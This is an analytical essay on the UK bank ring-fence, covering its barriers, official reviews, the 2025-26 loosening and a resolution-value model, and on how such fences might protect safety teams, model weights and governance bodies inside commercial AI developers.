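# Ring-fencing safety functions inside commercial AI developers: what the experience of banks shows

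## What a ring-fence is and what it might protect in an AI developer

A ring-fence is a set of legal, financial, governance and operational barriers that protects one function of a corporate group from the rest of the group, while the same shareholders still own all of it. In the best-known example, the UK has required its largest banking groups since 1 January 2019 to hold household deposits in a separate company, the ring-fenced bank, which may not do most kinds of investment banking. Five groups currently have one: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander. Commercial AI developers also have functions that matter a great deal to outsiders and that the rest of the company could damage or overrule, which raises the question of whether ring-fencing would work there too.

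Suppose a large bank's traders have lost more than the bank can bear, and the authorities find out on a Friday evening. On Monday morning, millions of customers will expect to buy food and receive wages through their accounts. If the trading desks and the current accounts share one company and one balance sheet, the authorities can't let the traders fail without freezing the accounts, so the government has two days to find the money to rescue the whole bank. A ring-fence puts the accounts in a separate company with its own capital, its own directors and computer systems that keep running even if the trading business fails. The authorities can keep that company open or sell it, and deal with the traders' creditors separately.

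### The four barriers

The Independent Commission on Banking, chaired by the economist Sir John Vickers, proposed the British design in its *Final Report* (2011). The design puts the protected function in a separate company. This separation matters because the authorities' powers over a failing bank apply first to legal entities, and because outsiders can hardly monitor dealings between two activities that share one set of accounts.

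Being a separate company does little to protect a ring-fenced bank if, as the Commission pointed out could happen in the extreme case without limits, the bank consists of one large loan to the rest of its group. The financial barrier therefore requires the bank to meet its capital and liquidity requirements alone and to deal with its sister companies as it would with unrelated firms, at market prices and with a cap on loans. The bank may pay dividends to its parent, but needs the regulator's approval for any payment that would take its capital below the required level.

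The governance barrier concerns who runs the company. The Commission wanted independent non-executives to hold most board seats, with one of them as chair and no more than one sitting on another board in the group. It doubted that financial rules could work for long if the people applying them were loyal to the parent.

Finally, the operational barrier secures the staff, data and computers that the function needs from day to day. Banks usually draw these from the wider group as shared services. To secure them, the Commission accepted contracts with a supplier, a separate service company, or outright ownership by the ring-fenced bank. It was wary of relying on contracts alone, because a supplier that suddenly loses most of its other income may not survive to honour them. Barclays had argued that a separate service company would make the rest of the fence unnecessary. The Commission disagreed,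 because the bank's assets and debts would all remain on one balance sheet and would be hard to separate over a weekend in a crisis.

This kind of ring-fence falls between an ordinary internal department and full separation, which bans common ownership.

| | Ordinary department | Ring-fenced company | Full separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The company | The same group | Unrelated shareholders |
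| Money | A budget that management sets | Its own capital, with limits on dealings with the group | Entirely its own |
| Leadership | Management appoints and dismisses | A board with an independent majority | Its own board, answerable to its own shareholders |
| If the rest fails | It usually fails too | It should be able to carry on | No ownership tie, though markets may still spread the damage |
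| If it runs short itself | It depends on management | The group may put in capital | It has no parent to ask |

Supporters of full separation told the Commission that the parts of a banking group survive or fail together, because depositors who hear of a disaster in one part lose confidence in the whole. They added that managers of a combined group will always have reasons to deepen the links that the rules are meant to limit. The Commission accepted the point about reputation but argued that a group will normally rescue its retail bank to protect its reputation, while a free-standing retail bank would have nobody to rescue it. It also cited analysts' estimates that diversification might save the banks up to £4 billion a year, though it called the empirical evidence mixed, and it saw obstacles to full separation in European law. The rescue argument is the strongest of the three, but it depends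 on the parent having money to spare when the retail bank needs it.

### From Glass-Steagall to the British fence

Full separation came before ring-fencing, when the United States Congress barred commercial banks from investment banking in the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933. *Structure and Resolution in Banking* (Duncan and Nolan, 2026) describes how that division lasted six decades, until its repeal opened the way to large conglomerates. It had weakened before then, partly because new kinds of derivative let deposit-taking banks do things that the Act's drafters had not foreseen. The Vickers commission took this as a warning against defining a ring-fence by a list of products. *Ring-fencing Banks* (Campbell and Moffatt, 2016) recounts that, by the eve of the 2007 crisis, the accepted view was that universal banking, in which one bank offers every service, was the most efficient arrangement.

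Royal Bank of Scotland had bought most of the Dutch bank ABN AMRO, largely with borrowed money, and at the end of 2007 Royal Bank of Scotland's equity was 1.2% of its assets. It then made heavy losses, many of them in trading, structured credit and derivatives. Shareholders put in £12 billion in 2008, which was not enough, and the government added £45 billion.

The Vickers commission reported in 2011, Parliament passed the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act in 2013, and the regime took full effect in 2019. The United States adopted only the Volcker Rule, a narrower restriction on particular activities, and a European Union plan for structural separation stalled. The British government now intends to keep the ring-fence but loosen it, and set out its proposals in HM Treasury's *Safeguarding Stability, Enabling Growth* (2026).

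The Commission did not claim that the fence would solve every bank failure. Of the banks that got into trouble in the crisis, it rated the fence most useful for Royal Bank of Scotland and least useful for Northern Rock, which got only 23% of its funding from retail deposits and collapsed when it could no longer borrow in wholesale markets. The Commission was arguing for its own proposal, but the contrast is sensible, because a fence protects the business inside it from dangers outside, and Northern Rock's troubles came from its own business.

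### Resolution, control functions and the three lines model

Resolution is the process by which authorities keep a failing bank's vital services running while shareholders and creditors bear the losses. They may sell some of the bank's activities, wind down others, or move some into a temporary "bridge bank" under new management. In March 2023, for instance, the Bank of England sold the British arm of Silicon Valley Bank to HSBC's ring-fenced bank over a weekend, without taxpayer support.

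A ring-fence is supposed to make this sort of operation easier by settling in advance what belongs to the part worth saving, but it cannot settle everything. The Ring-fencing and Proprietary Trading Independent Review (2022), chaired by Keith Skeoch, noted that the unfenced side of a large British bank also performs functions that the economy needs, so the authorities could not simply let that side go into insolvency. The weekend operation described above is therefore much simplified, and even a well-fenced group needs a workable plan for the part outside the fence.

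Banks also protect judgement from the pursuit of revenue without creating a separate company. They use control functions, which are units such as risk management, compliance and internal audit that check the units earning the money. Banks usually arrange these units according to the three lines model. The first line is the business units that take risks and manage them day to day. The second line is the risk managers and compliance officers, who set limits and challenge the business. The third line is internal audit, which examines the work of the first two and gives the board an independent opinion of it.

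Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes bringing that third line into AI companies. An audit team could find weak risk practices, give directors a more accurate picture and receive reports from whistleblowers. Schuett also concedes that senior managers, who are its colleagues, can capture such a team. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), assurance at the leading developers remains largely confined to narrow technical areas and leaves out much of what an internal auditor would normally examine, such as how decisions get made.

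### Three candidates inside an AI developer

A safety team assesses a model's dangerous capabilities, tests safeguards, studies alignment (how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend) or advises on release. The executives who set the team's budget and the launch date can interfere with all of this work. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A thief could steal them, executives could license or release them against advice, and creditors could claim them if the company failed. A governance body is a board, board committee, trust or foundation with formal power over management. The executives and investors it is supposed to restrain are the people best placed to interfere with it.

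None of these is much like a retail bank, which has customers and income and could in principle operate on its own. A safety team earns nothing, so someone must always fund it, and its work depends on close access to models that other people in the company are building. Its closest equivalent in a bank would be the risk department, a control function that has no ring-fence of its own. Weights are an asset and cannot decide how they are used, so a fence around them has to specify whose instructions the custodian will follow. A governance body sits above the company's management, whereas the British fence protects a subsidiary from its parent. The four barriers may still be useful in each case, but their relative importance will differ, and for some functions a barrier may have no obvious counterpart.

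### Commercial pressure and group failure

Group failure and commercial pressure are separate dangers that are easy to confuse. Group failure is the insolvency, forced sale or collapse of the company or group that a function belongs to. People responsible for revenue exert commercial pressure when they influence the function's decisions through orders, budgets, pay, promotion, dismissal or deadlines.

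The British ring-fence is mainly a defence against group failure. Campbell and Moffatt list the purposes that the legal scholar Steven Schwarcz attributes to ring-fencing in general, and these are mainly defences against group failure too: better creditworthiness, survival when a related firm collapses, preservation of a business and its assets, and the smooth resolution of a failing bank. For example, the British utility Wessex Water survived the collapse of its American parent, the energy company Enron, and the Independent Commission on Banking cited evidence that the utility's independent board was crucial to this.

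Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI until May 2024, wrote when he resigned that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*). This is one departing employee's account, but it describes pressure inside a fast-growing company. Five months later, OpenAI was seeking $6.5 billion from investors at a valuation of $150 billion. Separate capital and a plan for insolvency would not have helped Leike's team, because its problem was the company's priorities and the company was in no danger of closing.

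Caputo (2024), in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, shows how such pressure can operate without anybody giving an improper order. OpenAI then had a Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed evidence of dangerous capabilities and made recommendations to the company's leaders and board. The chief executive appointed its members in consultation with the board, and the company's published framework did not protect them from removal. The directors therefore relied on information from people the chief executive had chosen. Moving the group into a separate subsidiary with five years' money in the bank would not solve this problem if the power of appointment stayed the same.

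Caputo recommends that the board ratify appointments and that members have protection against removal, as officials at independent American agencies do. These measures would make it harder to punish an unwelcome finding, but they would not help if the company could no longer pay its staff. Caputo also suggests a fund for safety work that does not depend on the company's growth. This would help against both dangers, provided the company's creditors could not reach the money.

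A developer could place its model weights in a bankruptcy-remote entity, a company designed so that it and its assets stay out of its owner's insolvency proceedings. But if that entity licensed the weights back on unrestricted terms, the developer's executives could still release the model whenever they liked.

Some of the British rules limit what a parent can make its retail bank do. An independent board can refuse to pay a dividend, and arm's-length pricing stops the group from passing losses on bad assets to depositors. But these rules protect the bank's money. A ring-fenced bank is itself a commercial business, and the ring-fence was not designed to shield its staff from the profit motive.

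### The kinds of evidence

Official reviews give the closest view of how a ring-fence works in practice, because reviewers can question banks and supervisors directly. The Skeoch panel, which examined the first three years of the British regime, found no evidence that banks were undermining the ring-fence. No ring-fenced group failed in that period, so the finding concerns compliance and does not show how the ring-fence would perform if one did.

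Economic theory can address situations that have not yet happened, but only by assuming how the parts fit together. Duncan and Nolan use a model of a bank failing on a Friday evening to argue that better resolution often strengthens the case for a fence. The Skeoch panel had reasoned instead that the fence's benefits would shrink as resolution improved. The disagreement depends on whether a clean structure makes resolution work better or reduces the support it needs. Duncan and Nolan's result follows from their assumption that it does at least one of these.

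Statistical studies compare many firms and can detect effects that no single case would reveal, but they cannot easily separate the effect of a fence or a strong risk officer from the effects of other differences between the firms. Cases of fences under stress are vivid but few, and most come from banks and utilities, where a regulator backed the fence.

The record of AI developers is the most relevant evidence, but there is little of it. No developer is publicly known to have put its safety team, its weights or its governance body behind a bank-style fence with all four barriers. Some have built parts of one. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, for example, whose members have no financial interest in the company, forms part of the governance barrier. Weaker arrangements are also rare. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that most providers have documented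 no mechanism for independent oversight of safety decisions. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25% for having a board risk committee with explicit responsibility for AI safety, and both scored 90%. Those scores reflect what companies have documented, and a developer might have unpublished internal safeguards that outsiders have little means of checking. A commentator in Fortune (2026) made a related complaint that the organisations building the models also decide what counts as passing a safety test.

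## The British bank ring-fence: its rules and what official reviews found

Parliament set the purpose of the ring-fence in 2013. Treasury orders specify which activities belong on each side of it, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, writes most of the other rules. The PRA's *Ring-fenced bodies (RFBs)* (2016) explains its approach. By law, its rules must stop the rest of a group from disrupting the ring-fenced bank's deposit-taking, whether by acting, failing to act or becoming insolvent. The bank must also be able to make decisions independently, and must not depend on resources it would lose if a sister company failed. These aims go beyond surviving a group failure to include preventing harm by a solvent parent, which the detailed rules do much less to address.

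### Which banks and which activities

From 2019 the regime covered banking groups with more than £25 billion of core deposits (those from individuals and small businesses). Amendments in February 2025 raised the threshold to £35 billion. They also exempted larger banks whose trading assets are less than 10% of their Tier 1 capital (the capital that absorbs losses first), unless the bank belongs to a group of global systemic importance. The Ring-fencing and Proprietary Trading Independent Review had recommended such an exemption in 2022, arguing that a bank with no investment arm has nothing to be fenced off from. Seven groups originally had ring-fenced banks. TSB and Virgin Money, which did almost nothing but retail banking, are no longer on the list.

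Thresholds also change how banks behave. Under Germany's narrower rule, a bank whose trading passes a certain size must stop some risky kinds of trading or move them to a separate company. According to the Skeoch panel, no bank has ever set up such a company, because the banks stayed below the threshold or gave up the trading.

In Britain, deposits from individuals and small businesses go inside the fence, with exceptions for some wealthy customers. So do the deposit, withdrawal, payment and overdraft services for those customers' accounts. Trading in investments or commodities on the bank's own account has to stay outside, as do most loans to financial institutions. The law also barred ring-fenced banks from having branches or subsidiaries outside the European Economic Area, until the February 2025 amendments lifted that ban and left PRA rules to cover the risks. Ordinary lending, trade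 finance and other payment services may go on either side. Barclays and HSBC built large banks outside the fence for their investment and international business, while Lloyds and NatWest put most of their business inside. Santander UK moved most of its corporate and investment banking into a British branch of its Spanish parent.

A ring-fenced bank may still hedge its own risks and sell simple derivatives to customers, within caps. For example, the net market risk from those customer derivatives must stay below 0.5% of the bank's own funds.

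The ban on exposure to financial institutions has caused the most complaints. It is meant to keep deposits away from hedge funds and investment banks, but the legal definition also covers small mortgage brokers and financial advisers. The Skeoch panel describes one small firm that kept about £360,000, all its regulatory capital, in a savings account. In 2021 its bank realised that the firm counted as a financial institution and gave it 60 days' notice. The bank's ring-fenced side had decided not to serve such firms at all, although the law barred only lending to them, and its unfenced side took only bigger customers. The firm approached every other ring-fenced group and roughly 20 other banks, and received two offers, both conditional. Another bank was checking 1.3 million customer records against 22 official registers every day to identify which customers counted as financial institutions.

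### Money and dealings with the group

The PRA expects the ring-fenced bank and the investment bank to be sister companies, with neither owning the other. The ring-fenced bank and its subsidiaries must together meet capital and liquidity requirements without counting anything held elsewhere in the group. According to HM Treasury, the ring-fenced bank must also hold between 75% and 90% of the loss-absorbing capital and debt it would need if it stood alone. It must notify the PRA of dividends and similar payments to group companies outside the fence.

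When the regime began in 2019, the Prudential Regulation Authority's rulebook required the ring-fenced bank to manage transactions with the rest of its group by the standards it would apply to outsiders. For example, if it bought a hedge from a sister company, it had to pay a market price. The regulator's *CP10/26* (2026), a consultation paper on loosening the ring-fence, supports keeping this rule. Its reasons are that proper pricing stops the bank from losing value to the rest of the group, that an outside firm could more easily take over a deal made on ordinary terms, and that the bank's accounts give a truer picture of its performance.

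The rulebook also has a chapter on income dependence. A bank is dependent in this sense if a fall in its income, caused by events elsewhere in its group, would stop it from taking deposits. A safety team inside an AI developer always depends on the rest of the company in a similar way.

### Directors, risk officers and auditors

The chair of a ring-fenced bank must be an independent non-executive director, and so must at least half of the other directors. On a board of eleven, that means the chair and at least five others. No more than a third of the directors, or three on the same board, may be employees or directors of group companies outside the fence.

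The PRA does not consider a director independent if they have worked for the group in the past five years, had a material business relationship with it in the past three, or sat on one of its boards for more than nine years. It also excludes anyone who receives pay beyond a director's fee, has close family ties to the group's managers, or is associated with an influential shareholder. The bank must publicly advertise vacancies for independent directors. However, the parent remains the shareholder and has the usual power to elect and remove directors.

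The ring-fenced bank's chief risk officer and head of internal audit may not do the same job for the rest of the group. Each must have enough staff, and it must always be clear which people are working for the ring-fenced bank. The head of internal audit must be able to go straight to the board. As far as practicable, the bank must avoid depending on any employee who would stop working for it if another group company became insolvent.

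The rules on pay are less strict. A bank's pay policy must not encourage risks that would undermine the ring-fence, but its staff may, subject to conditions, receive shares in another group company. This can give them a personal stake in the whole group's commercial success. That may be acceptable when the main danger is insolvency, but a safety team whose advice could delay a product would still face much of the commercial pressure.

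The board's independence is also limited. Under the PRA's guidance, which the Skeoch panel endorsed, the board should normally follow its parent's instructions and adopt group policies, but refuse when obeying would break the ring-fencing rules. If a parent tells the bank to lend to its sister on cheap terms, the directors must refuse, backed by a regulator that can fine the bank, penalise individuals and ultimately force the group to restructure. The ring-fence gives them no special right to resist a commercial strategy merely because they dislike it. The British board rules therefore depend on directors having legal duties to uphold. An AI developer could copy the rules on board membership and still gain little unless it also specified what the directors must refuse.

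Banks told the panel that the governance rules were excessive. The panel compared the rules with the code for listed companies and found that they mostly repeated accepted good practice. It wanted to keep them in the rulebook because the PRA cannot punish a bank for departing from guidance. It also noted that the PRA had relaxed the rules for individual banks where they proved unduly burdensome. Financial Institutions News' *PRA reviews ring-fencing rules* (2024) reports that the regulator later saw grounds for making some of these relaxations last longer.

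### Shared services

Three short rules form most of the operational barrier, and the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Appendices to CP10/26* (2026) reproduces their text. Under rule 9.1, a ring-fenced bank may take the services it regularly needs from another company in its group only if that company is also inside the ring-fence or only provides services. For example, the bank may use a data centre belonging to a dedicated service company, but not one belonging to the group's investment bank. The rule does not restrict suppliers outside the group.

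Rule 9.2 covers contracts for services that the bank needs to take deposits, whoever the supplier is. The contract must not let the supplier stop or materially change the service because of something another group company does or fails to do, or because that company's finances worsen. Rule 9.3 makes a limited exception where one service company relies on another.

Rule 9.1 is the stricter of the two main rules because it restricts who may supply the bank, whatever the contract's terms. A safety team that ran its tests on its developer's computing cluster would break an equivalent rule.

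### The Skeoch review

The Act required an independent review after the regime's first two years, and the Treasury appointed the six-member Skeoch panel in 2021. The panel's call for evidence drew twelve submissions from firms and industry bodies. The panel also held more than 100 meetings with regulators, banks, customer groups, academics and others, and read the Bank of England's unpublished resolution plans. Much of this material was confidential, so outsiders cannot check some of the panel's judgements.

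The panel concluded that ring-fencing had helped make retail banking more resilient. The main capital ratio of groups with ring-fenced banks was more than three times its 2007 level, and the ring-fenced banks held about one and a half times the liquid assets they needed for a 30-day stress. But worldwide reforms had also raised capital and liquidity at unfenced banks, and the panel said it was difficult to quantify how much ring-fencing itself had contributed.

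The panel's finding on supervision is more convincing, although it also lacks a measurement. The PRA told the panel that ring-fenced banks were easier to supervise. Most of their assets are mortgages and commercial loans, their boards concentrate on one business, and each has to submit its own assessments of capital and liquidity. The PRA was describing its own work, but it makes sense that separate accounts and a separate board would reveal problems that a group's combined figures hide. Supervisors also get this benefit when there is no crisis.

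The panel was more doubtful about the fence's value when a bank fails. The fence would help most if the investment bank collapsed while the retail bank stayed healthy, which the panel thought unlikely. The Independent Commission on Banking had rated the fence most useful for the case of Royal Bank of Scotland, but that bank lost £32 billion on loans between 2007 and 2010, compared with about £18 billion on credit trading. HBOS, Northern Rock and Bradford & Bingley failed without doing any investment banking. This history suggests that retail and commercial lending alone can cause a bank to fail. The Royal Bank of Scotland figures are limited evidence for this, however, because they do not separate household loans from corporate loans, which a group may keep outside the fence.

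The part of a bank outside the fence has also become harder to let fail than the Commission expected. When the Commission proposed the fence, the services considered critical were deposits and overdrafts. Regulators now also count derivatives, custody of securities and settlement of trades, many of which have to be provided outside the fence.

The Bank of England's main plan for a large group is therefore a bail-in, in which it writes down shareholders' claims and turns some of the group's debt into shares, so that the whole group has capital again and stays open. Over the weekend of a bail-in, the Bank might suspend parts of the ring-fence and move spare capital or cash between the retail bank and the investment bank, in either direction. This is why the panel expected the fence's benefits to shrink. Separating the parts years earlier matters less once a group can show that it can reorganise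 itself quickly in a crisis. Duncan and Nolan's model suggests the opposite.

In support, the panel cited a Bank of England estimate of the implicit government guarantee, which is the advantage a bank has because its creditors expect a rescue. The Bank estimated that the guarantee was worth about £45 billion to British bank shareholders in 2010 and less than £5 billion at the end of 2016, and credited the fall to the new resolution regime. But the estimate stops two years before the ring-fence took full effect, so it cannot show how much further the completed ring-fence reduced the guarantee.

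Using the banks' own figures, the panel estimated that the fence cost them about £2.9 billion to set up and £1.5 billion a year afterwards. It found the regime "worth retaining at present". It also recommended a new power to release banks from the regime once the authorities judge that they can handle the banks' failure by other means.

### The changes of 2025 and 2026

The 2025 amendments left most of the underlying law unchanged. In July 2025 the Chancellor announced that the government would uphold the ring-fence while pursuing "meaningful reform" to support growth. HM Treasury published the resulting review in May 2026 and proposed changes to the Act itself. The PRA would no longer have to make a ring-fencing rule where other banking rules already achieve its purpose, and much of the detail on barred activities would move from legislation into the PRA's rulebook, where it is easier to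 amend.

| Part of the fence | From 2019 | Since February 2025 | Proposed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit threshold | £25 billion | £35 billion, with an exemption for banks that trade little | A review every three years, starting in 2028 |
| Barred activities | A near-total ban on own-account trading, with exceptions for hedging and simple derivatives | More kinds of derivative, and stakes in small firms up to 10% of Tier 1 capital | An allowance for barred business, and a wider range of derivatives |
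| Exposure to financial institutions | Barred, with exceptions | Up to £100,000 allowed | Certain retail investment funds and vehicles that finance small firms or infrastructure |
| Lending to the group | At arm's length | At arm's length | At arm's length |
| Shared services | Only from dedicated service companies or from inside the fence | No change | Special rules deleted |

The largest change is the allowance, which HM Treasury detailed in a consultation in July 2026. A ring-fenced bank could do business that the regime otherwise forbids, up to 10% of its risk-weighted assets for credit risk. These are its loans and similar assets, each scaled by how risky it is. The total includes the new business, so a bank with £90 billion of these risk-weighted assets could add £10 billion, which is 10% of the resulting £100 billion. Market risk and some other risks from the new business would also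 use up the allowance.

Banks would average both sides over 36 months. This prevents sudden changes in the limit, but would also let a bank that had barely used its allowance go well above 10% for a time.

The Treasury estimates that the allowance could support up to £80 billion of finance for businesses and infrastructure, though this is a maximum rather than a forecast. It argues that growing companies now have to leave the ring-fenced bank when they need more complex products, and that they may then pay more, because retail deposits cost banks about 0.7 percentage points less than wholesale funding between 2010 and 2019. Banks have made little use of the permission they received in 2025 to invest in small firms, though its narrow conditions may explain that. They would have to publish how they used the new allowance, including which sectors benefited and what share of clients had headquarters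 in Britain, but the proposed limit depends on the amount of risk, regardless of whether the business helps the British economy.

The Treasury would replace a list of permitted derivatives with a test taken from international capital rules. Ring-fenced banks could sell customers any derivative that those rules do not classify as exotic, as long as its value depends on observable market prices. Derivatives based on cryptoassets would remain banned. This sensibly addresses the Commission's earlier concern about lists of products.

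The Treasury did refuse an important request from some banks, which wanted their ring-fenced companies to lend spare deposits to the unfenced side without holding capital against the loans. Other banks feared that this would weaken depositors' confidence in the fence. The Treasury concluded that such lending would make the two sides financially dependent on each other and endanger core services if a bank failed.

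### The plan to delete the shared services rules

The PRA published its own consultation on the same day in July, proposing to delete rules 9.1, 9.2 and 9.3. It says that banks have complained mainly about rule 9.1, which applies to every regular service, however trivial. Property managers and junior lawyers cannot work on both sides of the fence. A ring-fenced bank cannot use its sister company's market-risk experts to hedge its risks, or share staff who support corporate sales.

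The PRA believes that newer rules now serve the same purpose more flexibly. The most important are its rules on operational continuity in resolution, which also apply to many banks outside the ring-fence. A bank must identify its critical services, and its contracts must require suppliers to keep providing them during a resolution as long as the bank pays. It must also have arrangements for moving those services to another supplier or separating them from the group. Suppliers within the group must have access to liquid funds worth at least a sixth of their annual overheads. Other rules require banks to test how they would cope with disruption and to plan how they would leave an important supplier.

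These protections are substantial, but they do not match the old rules exactly. The continuity rules cover only critical services. The contract rule that the PRA offers as the counterpart of rule 9.2 applies when a group company is in financial trouble or in resolution. Rule 9.2 also applies when a healthy group company's act or failure to act would give the supplier a reason to stop. The arm's-length rules may cover part of this gap. The gap matters little if the fence exists only for insolvency, but a safety function exposed to commercial pressure would need to close it.

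The expected savings are modest and very uncertain. The PRA asked banks what the rules cost them, but they gave no figures, so it started from the Treasury's 2013 estimate of the yearly operating cost of ring-fencing, which is £560 million to £1.7 billion in today's money. It assumed that rules on dealings within the group account for 10% to 20% of this, and that the shared services rules account for half of that share. This gives a saving of £28 million to £170 million a year, or 0.1% to 0.7% of the ring-fenced banks' administrative expenses. Starting instead from the Skeoch review's later cost figure gives a range of roughly £28 million to £57 million, and the PRA accepts that the lower end is more likely. These figures exclude the one-off cost of reorganising.

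The PRA also accepts that ring-fenced banks would probably depend more on the unfenced side for their operations. It concedes the contracts might fail in "highly remote and compounding situations" and would rely on the Bank of England's planning powers to reduce that risk.

The Treasury's consultation closed on 8 September 2026 and the PRA's on 14 October. Both plan to complete their changes in 2027. The Treasury's changes depend on a Financial Services and Markets Bill that was before Parliament when the consultations began.

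### What the reviews could not test

No British ring-fenced group has yet failed. Even the pandemic was a weak test of the ring-fence, because government and central bank support helped to increase the banks' cash. The spare liquidity of the five largest ring-fenced banks rose from £40 billion in March 2019 to £120 billion in September 2021. When the Skeoch panel reported, the Bank of England had stress-tested whole groups but not yet ring-fenced banks separately. The Bank did resolve Silicon Valley Bank's British arm by selling it, but that arm had no ring-fence.

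The replacement rules are also untested, because no ring-fenced group has had to rely on its continuity contracts in a failure. The PRA is therefore choosing the cheaper of two untested protections. It may be right, but the experience of the past seven years is not enough to tell.

The reviews also heard much more about the ring-fence's costs than about its benefits. A bank can describe a customer it had to turn away or a department it had to duplicate, but nobody can identify a crisis that the fence prevented. Depositors and taxpayers, who would gain most from the fence in a crisis, seldom answer technical consultations. Banks supplied much of the evidence to the Skeoch panel, and the Treasury says its 2026 review drew on "significant engagement" with them.

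The government had also decided the direction of the 2026 review before it began. The Chancellor asked it to look for ways to let ring-fenced banks offer more products, reduce inefficiencies and share more resources, but did not ask it to look for places where the fence might be too weak. The PRA has had to consider competitiveness and growth as a secondary objective alongside the safety of banks.

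### Simplification or erosion

Several facts support the view that this is sensible simplification. The Skeoch panel recommended exempting simple retail banks and aligning the ring-fence with the resolution regime years before the current growth agenda. The Commission itself had been willing to let a bank secure its services through contracts, although it distrusted contracts alone. The limits on lending within the group would stay, and the consultations would not change the main rules on boards and control functions. The Treasury also rejected the request that would have most damaged the financial barrier. The official papers show that banks asked for many of these changes, but they do not show that the regulators agreed against their own judgement.

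The case that the ring-fence is eroding rests on the combined effect of several changes. The threshold has gone up, ring-fenced banks may soon use cheap deposits to fund business that the fence was built to keep away from them, and they may come to rely on sister companies for computers and staff. In its cost-benefit analysis, the PRA mentions the Treasury's proposals but sets them aside on the ground that they would not materially alter the effect of deleting the rules. Moving detail into the rulebook would also make later changes quicker. Under Part 9B of the Financial Services and Markets Act, the Treasury can already order the regulator to include a provision in its rules or leave one out, though only for the purposes of the ring-fence. These changes fit the old warning from supporters of full separation that links across a fence tend to deepen. This has happened even though an Act of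 Parliament and a regulator constrain the banks, and an AI developer that built a fence voluntarily would have neither constraint.

Exempting banks that do hardly any trading does little harm, because they had little to fence off. The allowance does loosen the rules, within a clear limit, and its benefit is uncertain. Deleting rule 9.1 is the hardest change to justify. The complaints about lawyers and property managers support exempting minor services, but deletion would also let a ring-fenced bank depend on its investment bank for data processing. The PRA had itself considered milder options, such as clearer guidance on which services the rule covers and more exceptions for individual banks. It had granted only four such exceptions in the past three years.

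## What economic theory predicts

A few numbers are enough to show where Duncan and Nolan disagree with the Skeoch panel about whether better resolution makes a ring-fence less useful. But Duncan and Nolan's model covers only group failure. The most useful theory for commercial pressure is about how pay directs people's attention.

### The value of an orderly failure

In the model, the authorities take control of the failed bank and pay to keep its vital services open until they manage to sell or reorganise it. The table defines the terms and compares a weak fence with a strong one. The values are illustrative because Duncan and Nolan give no estimates.

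| Symbol | Meaning | Weak fence | Strong fence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ | Chance of completing a sale or reorganisation in any one period | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Π | Benefit to society when that happens | 5 | 5 |
| ζ | Scope of the operations that the authorities must keep running until then | 1 | 0.5 |
| R + γe | Usable capacity. R is the formal part, such as loss-absorbing debt, assured cash and rehearsed plans; e is the bank's own effort to prepare, and γ converts that effort into the same units | 2 | 2 |
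| κ | Cost of keeping services running for one period, equal to ζ/(R + γe) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| β | Weight on the next period's outcomes relative to this period's | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| V | Value of the whole orderly process | 2.70 | 4.30 |

The authorities pay κ in every period. With probability ρ they complete the sale, and society gains Π. Otherwise they begin the next period in the same position, which is worth βV today. So V = ρΠ − κ + β(1 − ρ)V, and solving for V gives:

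V = (ρΠ − κ) / (1 − β(1 − ρ))

For the weak fence, the numerator is 0.3 × 5 − 0.5 = 1 and the denominator is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.37, so V is about 2.70. For the strong fence, the numerator is 2.75 and the denominator is 0.64, so V is about 4.30. The strong fence is therefore worth about 1.59 more once the authorities start the process.

Part of the gain comes from a faster sale, which takes 1.7 periods on average instead of 3.3 because a retail bank with its own accounts, contracts and systems is easier to value and sell. The rest comes from having fewer interconnected operations to support until the sale. Speed matters more in this example. Doubling the chance of a sale in each period would by itself raise V to 3.91, while halving the scope would raise it only to 3.38.

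Spain's Banco Popular is an example of a quick exit. On 6 June 2017 the European Central Bank judged that it was failing or likely to fail. The next day the authorities sold it to Santander for €1, and it stayed open throughout. Duncan and Nolan credit its clean structure for the quick exit. But Banco Popular had a willing buyer and no British-style ring-fence, so the case is better evidence for a clean structure than for a legal fence.

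### Better failure plans and the value of a fence

Authorities don't always follow the plan they have prepared. When customers withdrew about $69 billion from Credit Suisse in early 2023, the Swiss state arranged a takeover by UBS instead. Duncan and Nolan write θ for the probability that the authorities do not use the orderly process. Society's expected loss is then:

S = S₀ − aϕ − (1 − θ)bV

Here S₀ is the loss if nobody intervenes, and ϕ is the tightness of the fence on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant a measures how much a tighter fence helps regardless of what the authorities do, and b converts V into the same units as the losses.

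With b set to 1 and the direct benefit left out, the strong fence's advantage of 1.59 has an expected value of 0.80 if the authorities have a 50% chance of using the orderly process, and 1.43 if the chance is 90%. If strengthening the fence costs 1.0 in the same units, it is worthwhile only at the higher chance. A credible plan makes the fence more valuable because the authorities are more likely to carry out the sale that the fence makes easier.

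The direct benefit, aϕ, works like insurance in case the state abandons the plan. In an earlier draft, Duncan and Nolan imagine a finance minister who rules out the formal process two hours after the bank fails and offers temporary public support instead. A strong fence would let the state limit that support to the retail bank rather than guarantee most of the group.

However, the authorities can also improve their plans by adding capacity, which in the formula reduces the advantage of a strong fence over a weak one. If R + γe doubles from 2 to 4, V rises to 3.38 for the weak fence and 4.49 for the strong one, so the advantage falls from 1.59 to 1.11. This happens because part of what a fence saves is the cost of keeping services running, which extra capacity has already reduced. The advantage falls whatever values one chooses. Duncan and Nolan also present a general theorem in which structure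 and capacity reinforce each other over some range, but this does not happen in the formula they derive from the Friday-evening story.

Duncan and Nolan therefore disagree with the Skeoch panel less than it seems. Their argument is stronger if resolution improves because authorities become more willing to use it, and the panel's is stronger if it improves because banks hold more usable resources. If both happen, the result depends on how much each changes. For example, moving from a 50% chance and a capacity of 2 to a 90% chance and a capacity of 4 raises the value of the strong fence from 0.80 to 1.00.

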